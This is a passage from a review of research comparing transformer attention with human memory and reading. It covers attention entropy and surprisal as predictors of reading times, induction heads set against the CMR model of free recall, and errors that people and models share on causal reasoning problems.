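Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent network with one attention head, which makes one retrieval per word. The head can attend only to earlier words, because in the theory the current word is already active. They trained 15 copies on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and also trained 10 of them to label each word's grammatical role. Copies without working attention were worse at predicting text, so the attention head does contribute to the network's predictions.

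They compared it with people on sentences from an earlier experiment, in which participants memorised a verb, saw the beginning of a sentence and judged whether the verb could come next. For "cuts", the beginning might be "The drawer with the handle really" or "The drawer with the knife really". Drawers don't cut, so the verb fits neither beginning, but people accepted it more often after the one with "knife". The experiment also tested whether a noun's number could distract people, such as the plural "handles" before the plural verb "open".

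Timkey and Linzen's linking hypothesis was that the chance of rejecting the verb equals the subject's share of the attention that the two nouns receive:

relative attention = weight on subject / (weight on subject + weight on other noun)

If the drawer gets 0.30 and the knife 0.20, for example, the result is 0.60, which predicts that 60% of people will reject the verb. The network's relative attention fell when the other noun matched the verb in meaning or number. When it matched in both ways, the effects added up, as they did in people.

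The single attention head reproduces the direction of the human effects but not their strength. Without a matching distractor, people rejected the verb 75 to 90% of the time, but relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56, partly because the head spread its weight over many words. The head was also more susceptible to number than to meaning, a difference that people did not show. The human data are judgements about a memorised verb, which may involve more deliberation than ordinary reading.

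GPT-2 shows why a single attention head is useful for modeling memory retrieval during reading. Words that matched in grammatical number distracted one of its heads, but words that matched in meaning did not, and another head showed the opposite pattern. Examining only one of these heads, however, would lead to the wrong conclusion about what distracts GPT-2 as a whole.

### Attention entropy

Ryu and Lewis proposed attention entropy as a word-by-word predictor of reading times. It is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its weight across many. They hypothesized that diffuse attention reflects competition among items stored in memory, and found that a selected head's attention became more diffuse when a distractor resembled the subject.

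Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, adapted the measure to ordinary text, where later words have more candidates to spread attention over. They ignored the weight on the current token, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and divided by the highest entropy possible:

normalised attention entropy = −Σ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ / log₂ n

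Here aⱼ is the rescaled weight of earlier token j, and n is the number of earlier tokens. If a head gives a weight of 0.50 to the current token and 0.45, 0.025 and 0.025 to three earlier ones, the rescaled weights of the earlier tokens are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The sum is 0.137 + 0.216 + 0.216 = 0.569, and dividing by log₂ 3 (about 1.585) gives 0.36. If the rescaled weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the result is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

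Entropy does not depend on which word gets the attention weight. A head that puts 0.90 on "warehouse" has the same entropy, 0.36, as one that puts 0.90 on "resident", but a reader who retrieved "warehouse" would have misunderstood the sentence.

Oh and Schuler calculated the entropy of the attention weights in the top layer of GPT-2 small and summed it over the 12 heads. In their best version, they multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector so that attention sinks would count for less. They tested the measure on Natural Stories, a collection of ten stories that 181 people read one word at a time, pressing a button to reveal each next word.

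They included surprisal in the same analysis. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is the standard predictor of reading times, and it requires no assumption about memory. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

In the Natural Stories corpus, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with 6.87 milliseconds of extra reading time, compared with 2.56 for surprisal. In the Dundee corpus, which records the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials, entropy had no significant effect, while surprisal had an effect of 4.22 milliseconds. A second measure, the total change in attention weights from one word to the next, predicted reading times in both corpora, but in Natural Stories it added nothing significant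 once entropy was included in the analysis.

### Retrieving words or phrases

Yoshida and colleagues asked what the stored items are. They compared an ordinary transformer with a Transformer Grammar, which processes a sentence together with labelled brackets that mark its phrases. When a phrase such as "the blue bird" is complete, the model condenses it into a single vector, and later words attend to that vector instead of the three words. Both models had 16 layers, 8 heads per layer and 252 million parameters, and learned from the same 42 million tokens of newspaper text.

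The reading times again came from Natural Stories, with 724,883 observations from 180 readers after exclusions. The regression already included word length, position, the frequency of single words, pairs and triples, the number of unfinished items a reader would have to hold in memory, and surprisal from both models. Yoshida and colleagues measured how much adding a model's attention entropy raised the log-likelihood of the reading times. In a separate analysis, they added surprisal to a regression that already included entropy.

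| | Entropy: gain in log-likelihood | Entropy: effect (ms) | Surprisal: gain in log-likelihood | Surprisal: effect (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over syntactic structures | 96.3 | 2.91 | 265 | 4.63 |
| Attention over words | 35.2 | 1.77 | 299 | 5.31 |

The effects are for a one-standard-deviation increase at the current word, and the mean reading time was 335 milliseconds, so entropy shifts reading times by less than 1%. The gain of 96.3 makes each reading time about 0.013% more probable on average. Individual reading times are very noisy, so even a good predictor would produce only a small gain per observation, and surprisal's gain is only about three times as large. But an effect this small could come from almost anything that varies with entropy.

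The two entropies each improved the fit when the other was already in the regression. Yoshida and colleagues infer that people have two memory representations, one of syntactic structures and one of word sequences, and that attention can serve as a general procedure for retrieving from both. That is a large conclusion to draw from this result, because two imperfect measures of the same thing can also each improve a fit, just as two thermometers with different errors predict the temperature better than one. The two entropies are very highly correlated, so they may be measures of this kind.

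The syntactic model's entropy improved predictions more than the ordinary model's for several kinds of verb, where readers have to retrieve a subject. The ordinary model's entropy improved them more only for possessive pronouns such as "her". Entropy also remained a significant predictor alongside a measure of the distance to the words and phrases that a reader has to combine, so it is unlikely to reflect only that distance.

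Yoshida and colleagues gave the syntactic model the correct structure of each sentence before it had processed the whole sentence, which may have been an unfair advantage. When they repeated the analysis with ten candidate structures that a parser proposed word by word, the gains fell to 76.6 and 28.0, but the syntactic model kept its lead.

It is less clear that condensing phrases helps. A variant that used the same brackets but left every word separately available had a gain of 86.3, compared with 96.1 for the full model in the same analysis, and the results varied a lot between training runs. Condensing also makes the model harder to apply to Van Dyke's sentences. By the time the syntactic model reaches "was complaining", it has condensed everything from "the resident" to "dangerous" into one vector. It can no longer attend to "warehouse" separately, so its entropy at that verb cannot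 measure competition between "resident" and "warehouse".

### Surprisal as a rival explanation

A reader might slow down at a verb because retrieving the subject is hard, or because the verb was unexpected. In the table, surprisal improves the fit far more than entropy does. Oh and Schuler had found the reverse on the same corpus, with an effect of entropy more than twice that of surprisal. The studies used different models, controls and ways of allowing for delayed effects, and the relative importance of the two measures evidently depends on such choices. Both studies found that entropy has some effect, but this is not an independent replication because they analysed the same readers.

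Sentences on which the two measures make different predictions are more informative. Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, discuss a well-known case:

- "The firemen that called the residents attacked the house"
- "The firemen that the residents called attacked the house"

People read "called" more slowly in the second sentence. GPT-2's surprisal at the verb doesn't differ between the sentences, presumably because "the residents" has already revealed the structure. In later work by Ryu and Lewis, attention entropy at the verb did differ, in the direction that matches the reading times. People are also slower at "the residents" in the second sentence, which surprisal predicts but entropy does not. The result at the verb is the clearest evidence that entropy captures a difficulty that surprisal misses, although it comes from a single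 construction.

Dotlačil and Takmaz looked for one measure that would do both jobs. They used a transformer whose layers work by lowering a quantity called energy, which is high when a word is hard to fit into its context. Part of it depends on attention and, for a single head, is

attention energy = −ln Σ exp(sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the attention score of token j before the softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give −2.41, while scores of 12, 11 and 10, which produce the same weights and so the same entropy, give −12.41. Unlike entropy, energy depends on how well the stored items match the query in absolute terms, which also determines activation in cue-based retrieval.

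They tested this model on 24 pairs of sentences like the ones about the firemen. At the verb, surprisal did not distinguish the two structures, but entropy and energy did. Adding energy to surprisal and entropy also improved predictions of reading times in Natural Stories and two other datasets. However, the effect at the verb appeared after the fifth of the model's six processing steps and disappeared after the sixth.

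Nor does the success of energy confirm that diffuse attention causes the difficulty. The sum in the formula can be split so that

attention energy = −(average score, weighted by attention) − entropy

More diffuse attention has higher entropy (measured in natural logarithms), which lowers the energy and should make the word easier. If energy is higher for the harder sentence even though attention is more diffuse, the increase has to come from poorer matches or from the part of the energy that doesn't involve attention.

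### Agreement errors as a test of both measures

Agreement attraction is harder to predict with both measures. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested surprisal from eleven models against a 2009 reading experiment. The experiment used sentences such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", in versions that made each noun and the verb singular or plural. People showed attraction only when the subject was singular and the verb wrongly plural. All eleven models predicted this effect, with surprisal falling by 2.4 bits on average when the second noun matched the verb. Nine also predicted a smaller effect for plural subjects, which the readers did not show.

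The models did much worse when the distracting noun stood outside a relative clause and the subject and verb inside it. People behaved as before, but the models disagreed with one another, and none reproduced the human pattern. Surprisal from current models therefore doesn't fully account for agreement processing. Von der Malsburg and Padó did not analyse attention, so their results don't show whether attention entropy would do better.

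*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) compares attention with human memory retrieval in four languages. Cue-based retrieval predicts that a noun distracts readers more if its form could also be used for a subject. In English, "gardens" could be a subject but the possessive "elves'" could not, and people make more agreement errors after "the statue in the elf's gardens" than after "the statue in the elves' garden".

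In English, both measures followed this pattern. Making "garden" plural lowered the surprisal of a wrongly plural verb by 2.01, compared with 0.54 for "elf's". Attention entropy rose by 0.095 for "garden" and 0.002 for "elf's", but the standard errors were above 0.04, so the difference is uncertain.

The other languages were less encouraging:

- German speakers make more errors when the distracting noun phrase could be a subject. Turk and Neu count German among their successes, but neither measure showed a clear difference. Surprisal fell by 0.60 when the phrase could be a subject and by 0.66 when it could not.
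- In Russian, surprisal reproduced the usual effect of ambiguous forms. It largely missed an unusual one, in which singular nouns that look plural cause more errors than real plurals. Entropy showed neither clearly.
- Turkish speakers are not affected by ambiguous forms, and neither were the measures. But entropy showed no clear attraction effect of any kind in Turkish, so its failure to respond to ambiguity means little.

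The English result also exposes a problem with the linking hypothesis. People read a wrongly plural verb faster when a plural noun precedes it, but if diffuse attention means slower reading, a rise in entropy at that verb predicts a delay. Cue-based retrieval can explain the speed-up because it includes what happens after a reader retrieves the wrong noun and overlooks the error. Entropy covers only the competition during retrieval, so it needs another rule to predict reading times in ungrammatical sentences.

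### Which heads and layers to measure

Entropy also depends on where in the model researchers measure it. Oh and Schuler chose the top layer because it feeds directly into the prediction, and Yoshida and colleagues followed them. But *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) used ablations to show that the attention that matters most for subject-verb number in GPT-2 small is in layer 6, in the middle of the model. None of the heads that Ryu and Lewis selected for their sensitivity to grammatical relations is in the top layer either. The entropy that predicts reading times may therefore come from heads that do not retrieve the subject.

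Adding up entropy across all the heads in a layer is also a problem because it mixes heads with different attention patterns. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) found some heads that attend strongly from the verb to its subject and others that spread their attention over everything before the verb. The second kind always has high entropy, whether or not the sentence contains a distractor.

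Turk and Neu instead chose the layer in which a verb's subject was most often among the five tokens the verb attended to most. Even in the best layers, the subject was among those five for only 48 to 69% of verbs. They then averaged attention across all the heads in that layer, which could hide a specialised head. They also measured attention in models like BERT, which, unlike people reading from left to right, can use the words after the verb.

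Selecting a single head is more precise, but with 144 heads to choose from, a few will probably resemble the human pattern by coincidence. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the head on one set of sentences and testing it on another, as Christian and colleagues did for gaze. Ablating the head could then show whether it affects how the model processes the verb. None of the reading-time studies ran such a test on the heads behind the entropy effect, and the results of Pinier and colleagues suggest that resemblance to people is a poor substitute for one.

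### Predictions from inner layers

The choice of layer matters for surprisal too. Earlier studies had found that surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones, and many researchers concluded that large models are less like people. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) showed that the earlier finding depends on using the final layer. They obtained next-word predictions from intermediate layers by applying the model's final output step directly to those layers' internal vectors.

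The researchers tested 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters on several kinds of human data. For the button-press times in Natural Stories, surprisal from the first fifth of a model's layers improved the fit more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. Most of the eye-tracking data showed a similar pattern. When the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones.

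With the simplest method, around 80% of the inner layers in the larger models typically outperformed the best final layer in the same family. So the number of layers probably doesn't explain the result, even though a model with 64 layers has more chances to produce one good match than a model with 12.

Surprisal from late layers better predicted some slower measures. In the Maze task, where people choose which of two words continues a sentence, it predicted response times much better than surprisal from early layers did. Late layers also tended to better predict the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to fast, shallow processing in people and late layers to slower, deeper processing. The pattern was less consistent for other measures, such as second-pass gaze durations. In tests on 13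 languages, the best layers tended to be later than in English.

"Human-like internally" is a generous description of these findings, because the early layers' surprisal resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. A good match with reading times may therefore mean that local word statistics account for much of the variation without anything like human memory. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

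The finding also complicates the evidence for attention. To show that entropy improves predictions beyond surprisal, Oh and Schuler, like Yoshida and colleagues, controlled for surprisal from the final layer, which is often not the layer that predicts reading times best. Some of the effect they attributed to retrieval could disappear with a better measure of surprisal. Yoshida and colleagues' controls for the frequency of word pairs and triples should partly address this, but none of these researchers compared entropy with surprisal from the best inner layer.

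### Building human memory limits into attention

Another approach is to change how attention works and test whether the model predicts human reading better. If people's memory limits shape their expectations, a transformer with similar limits should produce surprisal that fits reading times more closely. Earlier studies reported that making distant words less accessible improved the fit.

*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four limits on attention under the same conditions. Two depended on distance. One lowered a token's attention score in proportion to how far back it was, and the other let each layer attend only to the last few tokens. The remaining two depended on the content of the intervening words, as cue-based retrieval would suggest.

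Stick-breaking attention, one of the content-based limits, comes closest to interference in Van Dyke's sense. The nearest earlier word receives a share of the attention according to how well it matches, and each word further back receives a share of what is left. If "warehouse" receives 0.6, 0.4 remains, so a match of 0.8 for "resident" gives it a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, ignoring the other words. If "warehouse" had matched poorly and received 0.1, "resident" would have received 0.72.

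Bu and colleagues trained each version in two sizes on three collections of text, with three training runs for every combination, and tested them on six sets of English reading times. Content-based limits ranked highest, but none produced a statistically significant improvement over an ordinary transformer. The models had only two or four layers, so larger ones might behave differently.

This is the broadest test so far of whether human-like memory limits help, and it suggests that the earlier improvements depended on the particular models or texts. It is weaker evidence against interference in people, because Bu and colleagues compared the models with readers through surprisal, which reflects memory limits only if they change the model's next-word predictions. In cue-based retrieval, interference can also slow a reader who correctly expected the verb, because retrieving its subject takes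 time.

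## Induction heads and the order in which people recall words

When people recall a list of words without prompts, the order of their answers shows how each word leads to the next. After recalling one word, they tend to recall its neighbours in the list, especially the word that came after it. Induction heads have a similar bias, because they promote the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond this similarity to claim process correspondence, rewriting a well-known model of human recall as a pair of attention heads.

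### Two ways to build an induction head

Suppose a model has processed the tokens A B C D A B and has to predict the next one. The best guess is C, because C followed B the first time. An induction head at the final B attends to the C in position 3 and raises C's logit.

One head cannot do this alone, because it has to match the query at position 6 with the key at position 3, and the vector at position 3 initially holds information only about C and its position. An earlier head has to supply the link with B, which it can do in two ways.

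| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| What the earlier head does | At position 3, it attends to the previous token and copies "B" | At position 6, it attends to the earlier B and copies its position, 2 |
| Query at position 6 | B | The position after 2 |
| Matching key at position 3 | Preceded by B | Position 3 |
| What the induction head copies | C | C |

K-composition and Q-composition are named for what the earlier head changes, the key or the query. Researchers have found both in small two-layer, attention-only transformers. Both predict C, so they cannot be distinguished by their prediction alone, but they differ in timing. With K-composition, the model links B to C as soon as it processes C, even if B never returns, whereas with Q-composition it looks up the earlier B only when B recurs.

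### Free recall

In a free recall experiment, people see a list of words one at a time, then recall as many as they can in any order. According to *RECAPP-XPR*, which describes a smartphone application for such experiments, people usually begin recalling a longer list with one of its last words. They then tend to recall neighbouring words one after another (temporal contiguity), most often in forward order (forward asymmetry).

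They measure both with the conditional response probability. The lag is the distance in the list from one recalled word to the next, positive for forward moves and negative for backward ones. For each lag,

conditional response probability = moves made with that lag / moves with that lag that were possible

Suppose the list is "lamp, river, coat, apple, train" and someone recalls "river, coat, lamp, apple". The moves have lags of +1, −2 and +3. A move of +1 was possible after "river" and after "coat", but not after "lamp", because the person had already recalled "river". The person made that move one of the two times it was possible, so the probability at +1 is 0.5. A move of −1 was possible only after "river", and the person didn't make it, so the probability at −1 is 0.

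Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* that, across many lists, the next word recalled is most likely to be the one that came right after the last recalled word in the list (+1), followed by the one right before it (−1), then +2, −2 and +3.

### The contextual maintenance and retrieval model

Polyn, Norman and Kahana proposed the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) in 2009. It assumes that people have a mental context that changes gradually as they study a list. Each word changes the context as follows:

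tᵢ = ρ tᵢ₋₁ + β tᵢᴵᴺ

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, a vector of length 1, and tᵢᴵᴺ is what the word adds to it. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the new word, and ρ shrinks the old context so that the length stays at 1. For unrelated words, ρ = √(1 − β²). If β is 0.7, ρ is about 0.71, and after three words the third has a strength of 0.70 in the context, the second 0.50 and the first 0.36.

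During study, the model links each word to the context just before it. During recall, it is more likely to recall words whose stored context resembles the current one. Each recalled word changes the current context in two ways. It adds the same input it added during study, which is present only in the contexts of later words. It also brings back the context that preceded it in the list, which resembles the contexts of the words before and after it. A second parameter, γ, sets the balance between these two effects.

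For β = 0.7, the formulas give the following matches with the surrounding words, leaving out context carried over from earlier recalls:

| Lag | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word's own input only (γ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| The old context only (γ = 1) | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Mostly the old context (γ = 0.8) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

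The mixture in the last row ranks the lags as people do.

A larger β makes the recall curve sharper. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, so "river" matches only the context stored with "coat". With γ = 0, the model then recites the list in order. If β is 0.3, the matches in the first row become 0.30, 0.29 and 0.27 for the next three words, so the model hardly distinguishes between them. Ji-An and colleagues got perfect recitation with β = 1 and a human-like curve with β = 0.7.

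A β below 1 can help when memory is unreliable. If "coat" left only a weak trace, the context may still lead from "river" to "apple". But the people who recall the most words have sharper curves and a stronger forward preference than the rest.

### The memory model as a pair of heads

CMR stores the links from words to contexts in a matrix M. When a person studies word i, represented by the vector fᵢ, the model adds tᵢ₋₁fᵢᵀ to the matrix. Applying M to the current word fₖ then gives

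M fₖ = Σ (fᵢ · fₖ) tᵢ₋₁

The right-hand side compares the current word with every studied word and adds up the stored contexts, weighted by the results. This is what an attention head does, except that there is no softmax. The current word is the query, the studied words are the keys and their contexts are the values. A second matrix leads from contexts back to words in the same way. Ji-An and colleagues showed that the two matrices together work like a Q-composition pair. For A B C D A B, the steps are these:

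1. The first matrix finds the earlier B and retrieves the context stored with it, much as the earlier head retrieves B's position.
2. That context and B itself update the current context, which now resembles the context just after the first B.
3. The second matrix compares the current context with the stored ones. The best match is the one stored with C.

The mapping is exact for the form of each lookup but looser for what the two systems store. A context in CMR contains traces of recent words and builds up one word at a time. The simple transformer's position vectors do not depend on the words, and they are all available at once. To get from B to C, the induction head uses learned weights to shift the position by one, whereas CMR adds B to the old context.

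Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, proposed another mapping, which matches CMR with a recurrent translation network that has one attention mechanism. In their derivation, attention returns a blend of stored states that corresponds to the average of the contexts CMR would retrieve over many recalls. On any single recall, CMR retrieves the context of just one word, as in cue-based retrieval.

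### Do trained heads have human-like curves?

The algebra shows that a transformer could work like CMR. Ji-An and colleagues tested whether trained models resemble it, using twelve models that ranged from GPT-2 small to models with 12 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 common tokens in random order, then the same sequence again. For each token in the second copy, they recorded a head's attention scores for the tokens around its first occurrence, from lag −5 to +5. In GPT-2 small, several induction heads had higher scores for near tokens than for distant ones, and for later tokens than for earlier ones.

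They then found the CMR curve closest to each head's curve. For the 20 strongest induction heads across the models, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The results were similar for the top 50, 100 and 200 heads.

This comparison is less impressive than it looks. The error measure divides by the variance of the head's scores, probably across lags. If so, a flat line would have an error of about 1. A narrow bell curve centred on +1 should fit a sharply peaked head much better than a flat line, so the fitting procedure may have missed the best bell curves.

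CMR is also flexible. The researchers could choose from 4,620 combinations of three parameters, each with an adjustable scale, to match 11 points. One head that CMR fitted well attends mainly to the earlier copy of the current token, at lag 0. That isn't induction, and it has no equivalent in free recall, because the lag between one recalled word and the next can't be 0.

Another problem is that the curves show scores before the softmax. Suppose a head's score is 6 at lag +1 and 3 at lag +2. The curve falls by half, which looks gradual, but after the softmax the token at lag +1 has e³, or about 20, times the weight of the token at lag +2. A head can therefore have a human-like curve of scores and still take nearly all its information from one token.

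The fits also don't show whether the heads use Q-composition, since attention in a K-composition head would also peak at a lag of +1. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that CMR may not describe the mechanism in larger transformers.

The human-like curves arise through training. In the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, the fitted β rose early, while the models were rapidly getting better at predicting the repeated sequence. In the heads that best fitted CMR, β ended up in the range earlier studies had found for people. Heads that fitted CMR well were most common in the middle and later layers.

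To test whether these heads matter in ordinary text, Ji-An and colleagues ablated the 10% of heads closest to CMR. They measured how much each model benefited from extra context by how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 2,000 web texts, most models benefited less after this ablation than after removing the same number of random heads, with clear differences in GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The heads matter, but the human-like shape of their curves may not be the reason. Many of these heads are induction heads, and copying what came next would be useful even if the curve had a single spike at +1.

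### What models predict after a repeated word

Later studies examined the models' predictions as well as their attention. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word near the middle. They averaged the predictions over 5,000 shuffles so that associations between particular words would cancel out. If the models recalled words as people do, the words on either side of the repeated word's first appearance should have become more likely, and the word after it should have been more likely than the word before it.

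The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma had a single peak at lag +1 and lacked the human preference for lag −1 over more distant words. Llama's predictions were almost flat. The base version of Mistral peaked at lag 0, meaning it tended to repeat the current word.

The table shows the probability that the instruction-tuned models gave to the word at +1. The first column of figures is for conditions close to normal operation.

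| Model | 1 random head removed | 100 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37% | 6.87% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50% | 1.44% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.06% |

Removing induction heads lowered the peak in the three models that had one, while removing random heads raised it, perhaps because some of those random heads normally suppress copying. In the base version of Gemma, however, removing either kind lowered the probability at +1, which fell from 7.1% to 0.5% without 100 random heads and to 0.2% without 100 induction heads.

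Most of these probabilities are small. A model that expected one of the 500 words but had no preference among them would give each 0.2%, and Llama gave the next word less than that. Yet Llama could recite a list when the prompt made the task clear. Bajaj and colleagues showed it lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy except the last, which the model had to copy itself. The instruction-tuned Llama's conditional response probability at +1 was 0.98. It fell to 0.28 without 50 induction heads and to 0.90 without 50 randomly chosen heads.

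This is better evidence that induction heads support ordered recall, although the contrast weakened when the researchers removed more heads. When they removed 100, Llama's figures were 0.12 and 0.21, and removing random heads hurt Qwen more than removing induction heads. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably.

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, had already found a similar difference from people in GPT-2 models they trained from scratch. Attention declined with distance over the tokens after the earlier occurrence, but not over those before it. In most of the selected heads the decline was steep, and the excess attention fell to about a third within two to four tokens. Human contiguity, by contrast, extends over hundreds of seconds. Ablating the induction heads, about 5% of all heads, removed the models' preference for the next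 token, while ablating other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

A preference for the next token doesn't require attention heads. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) repeated one token several times among random ones and found peaks at +1 in four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models. State-space models carry information forward in a running state instead of retrieving it from stored tokens. In the transformers, ablating induction heads lowered the peak more than ablating random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the median difference in probability was only 0.000035. The study is most useful for showing that quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

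### Why different systems might recall forwards

Different systems may share a forward bias because going forwards is a good way to recall a list. Salvatore and Zhang trained their translation network to recall as many words as possible in any order. It learned to start with the first word and continue forwards, which is also the best strategy for CMR. Following the original order makes a system less likely to skip a word. In CMR, a word's own input also leads reliably to later words, whereas the old context leads equally to earlier and later ones.

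Ordinary human recall is less orderly, since people often start near the end of the list and sometimes go backwards. The network showed more of these patterns partway through training than at the end. When the researchers instead fitted it separately to each of 171 people's recalls, it predicted held-out recall curves more accurately than CMR did, but CMR was more accurate when there was less training data. CMR may be too simple to capture everything in the data, and other models can also reproduce human recall.

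Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, found that transformers also learn to recall words in order. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns, shuffling the correct answers so that no order was favoured. The models still tended to start at the beginning and recall the words consecutively. A recurrent network did the same, but T5, a transformer whose encoder processes the whole list in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere. In Marr's terms, people and models may match at the computational level because they face the same problem, even if they use different algorithms.

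Theories of human memory also explain the bias in more than one way. *GENESIS* (2025), a model of how memory for events interacts with general knowledge, produces it by including a time signal in each stored key. The bias weakens as the time signal is given less weight and disappears without it. CMR itself has several versions, including one in *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall* that fits recall both in any order and in the original order. A head that resembles CMR therefore resembles one theory of human recall, and its similarity to people depends on how well that theory describes them.

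### Remembering the order of a novel

Random word lists are a narrow test of memory. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) instead used the detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They recruited 97 people who had finished the book within the past 30 days, showed them pairs of 50-word passages and asked which came first. Two Llama 3.1 models answered the same questions with the whole novel in their input.

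People were near chance when the passages were close together and did better when they were far apart. The models showed the same pattern, and the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, did not differ significantly from people at any distance. This is weak evidence of a shared process, because any system that roughly tracks when each passage occurred would confuse close passages more often than distant ones.

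In each model, one attention head in particular attended to the original passage when that passage appeared again in the question, and retrieved a signal of how far into the book the passage was. When Pink and colleagues removed only this signal from the head's output, the models' accuracy fell by 10 to 15%, to near chance on average. Amplifying the signal in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%.

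The head resembles the first step of Q-composition and of CMR, in which a repeated item brings back its original position or context. The researchers chose the head because it carries information about time and did not fit it to human data, so CMR's flexibility is not a concern here. They had also found the signal using random words and confirmed it on other texts.

We don't yet know whether people use such a signal. When Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot, the models did about as well, so they evidently did not need the plot to work out the order. Readers might rely on plot heavily, for instance by reasoning that a murder has to come before its investigation. The researchers could not run the same test on people because they could not feasibly get enough of them to read an entire shuffled novel.

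## Evidence weighting and shared errors in reasoning tasks

When people and a model both answer a question correctly, they may have nothing in common except the right answer. Shared mistakes seem more informative. If a model fails on the same problems as people, and the logic of the problems doesn't explain why those are hard, the shared failures suggest, but don't prove, that both use the same process.

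Early examples of errors shared by people and language models came from logic puzzles. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the argument is about. But people tend to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same tendency in language models. For both models and people, content had a minor effect on the easiest of the paper's three tasks and a substantial effect on the hardest.

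That comparison covered only answers. Two studies from 2026 also examined attention heads, one using everyday causal problems and the other using a counting task.

### Everyday causal problems

For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short problems about ordinary situations, each with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets "colder" or "warmer". The problems covered 11 categories, such as whether an action changes an object's state, or where something is after a person turns around. In each category, some problems left out the outcome and others left out the cause. In the version of the soup problem that leaves out the cause, the soup gets colder and the reader has to say whether it was on the table or the stove.

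The researchers gave the problems to 46 models and to 142 people recruited online. Each person answered 55 problems, so about 18 people answered each one.

People were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy depended on details that a general rule would ignore. When the soup was on the stove, 85% said it would get warmer, but only 31% said that soup on the table would get colder. Yet 95% chose "table" when told the soup had got colder and asked where it was. Anyone who consistently applied the rule that a stove heats only what is on it would get all three right.

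The answers of gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google, best matched people's, and it was right 61% of the time. For each problem, the researchers subtracted the logit of the wrong answer from that of the right one. They averaged these differences within each of the 22 combinations of category and hidden part, and the averages had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. For example, both people and the model did worse when an action left an object unchanged. People's accuracy was 92% on problems where an object's state changed and 79% where it didn't.

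Agreement on individual problems within a category was only moderate, but it persisted after the researchers controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for GPT-2's surprisal, so familiar wording alone doesn't explain it. The 0.89 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many kinds of system could find problems about compass directions harder than problems about spilled water for the same reason.

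Studdiford and Lupyan attribute the effect of content to the different scenes that words call up. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. People got such problems right 64% of the time for distant places but only 58% for nearby things such as a painting. "Chicago" may bring to mind a map, where turning around obviously changes nothing, while "painting" suggests a room, where people think in terms of front and back.

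If so, paintings should be easier than distant places when the question is about front and back, but they were harder, at 67% compared with 75%. (The paper's discussion states the opposite of these reported results.) Nearby objects were harder in both kinds of problem, and the scenes don't explain why.

A further set of 96 problems tested the effect of content more directly, using six scenarios, each with 16 different nouns that should not affect the answer. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. With stew in place of coffee, under 1% answered correctly. Across this set, gemma-4-12b's leads correlated at 0.40 with human accuracy.

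### When an error may be a reasonable reading

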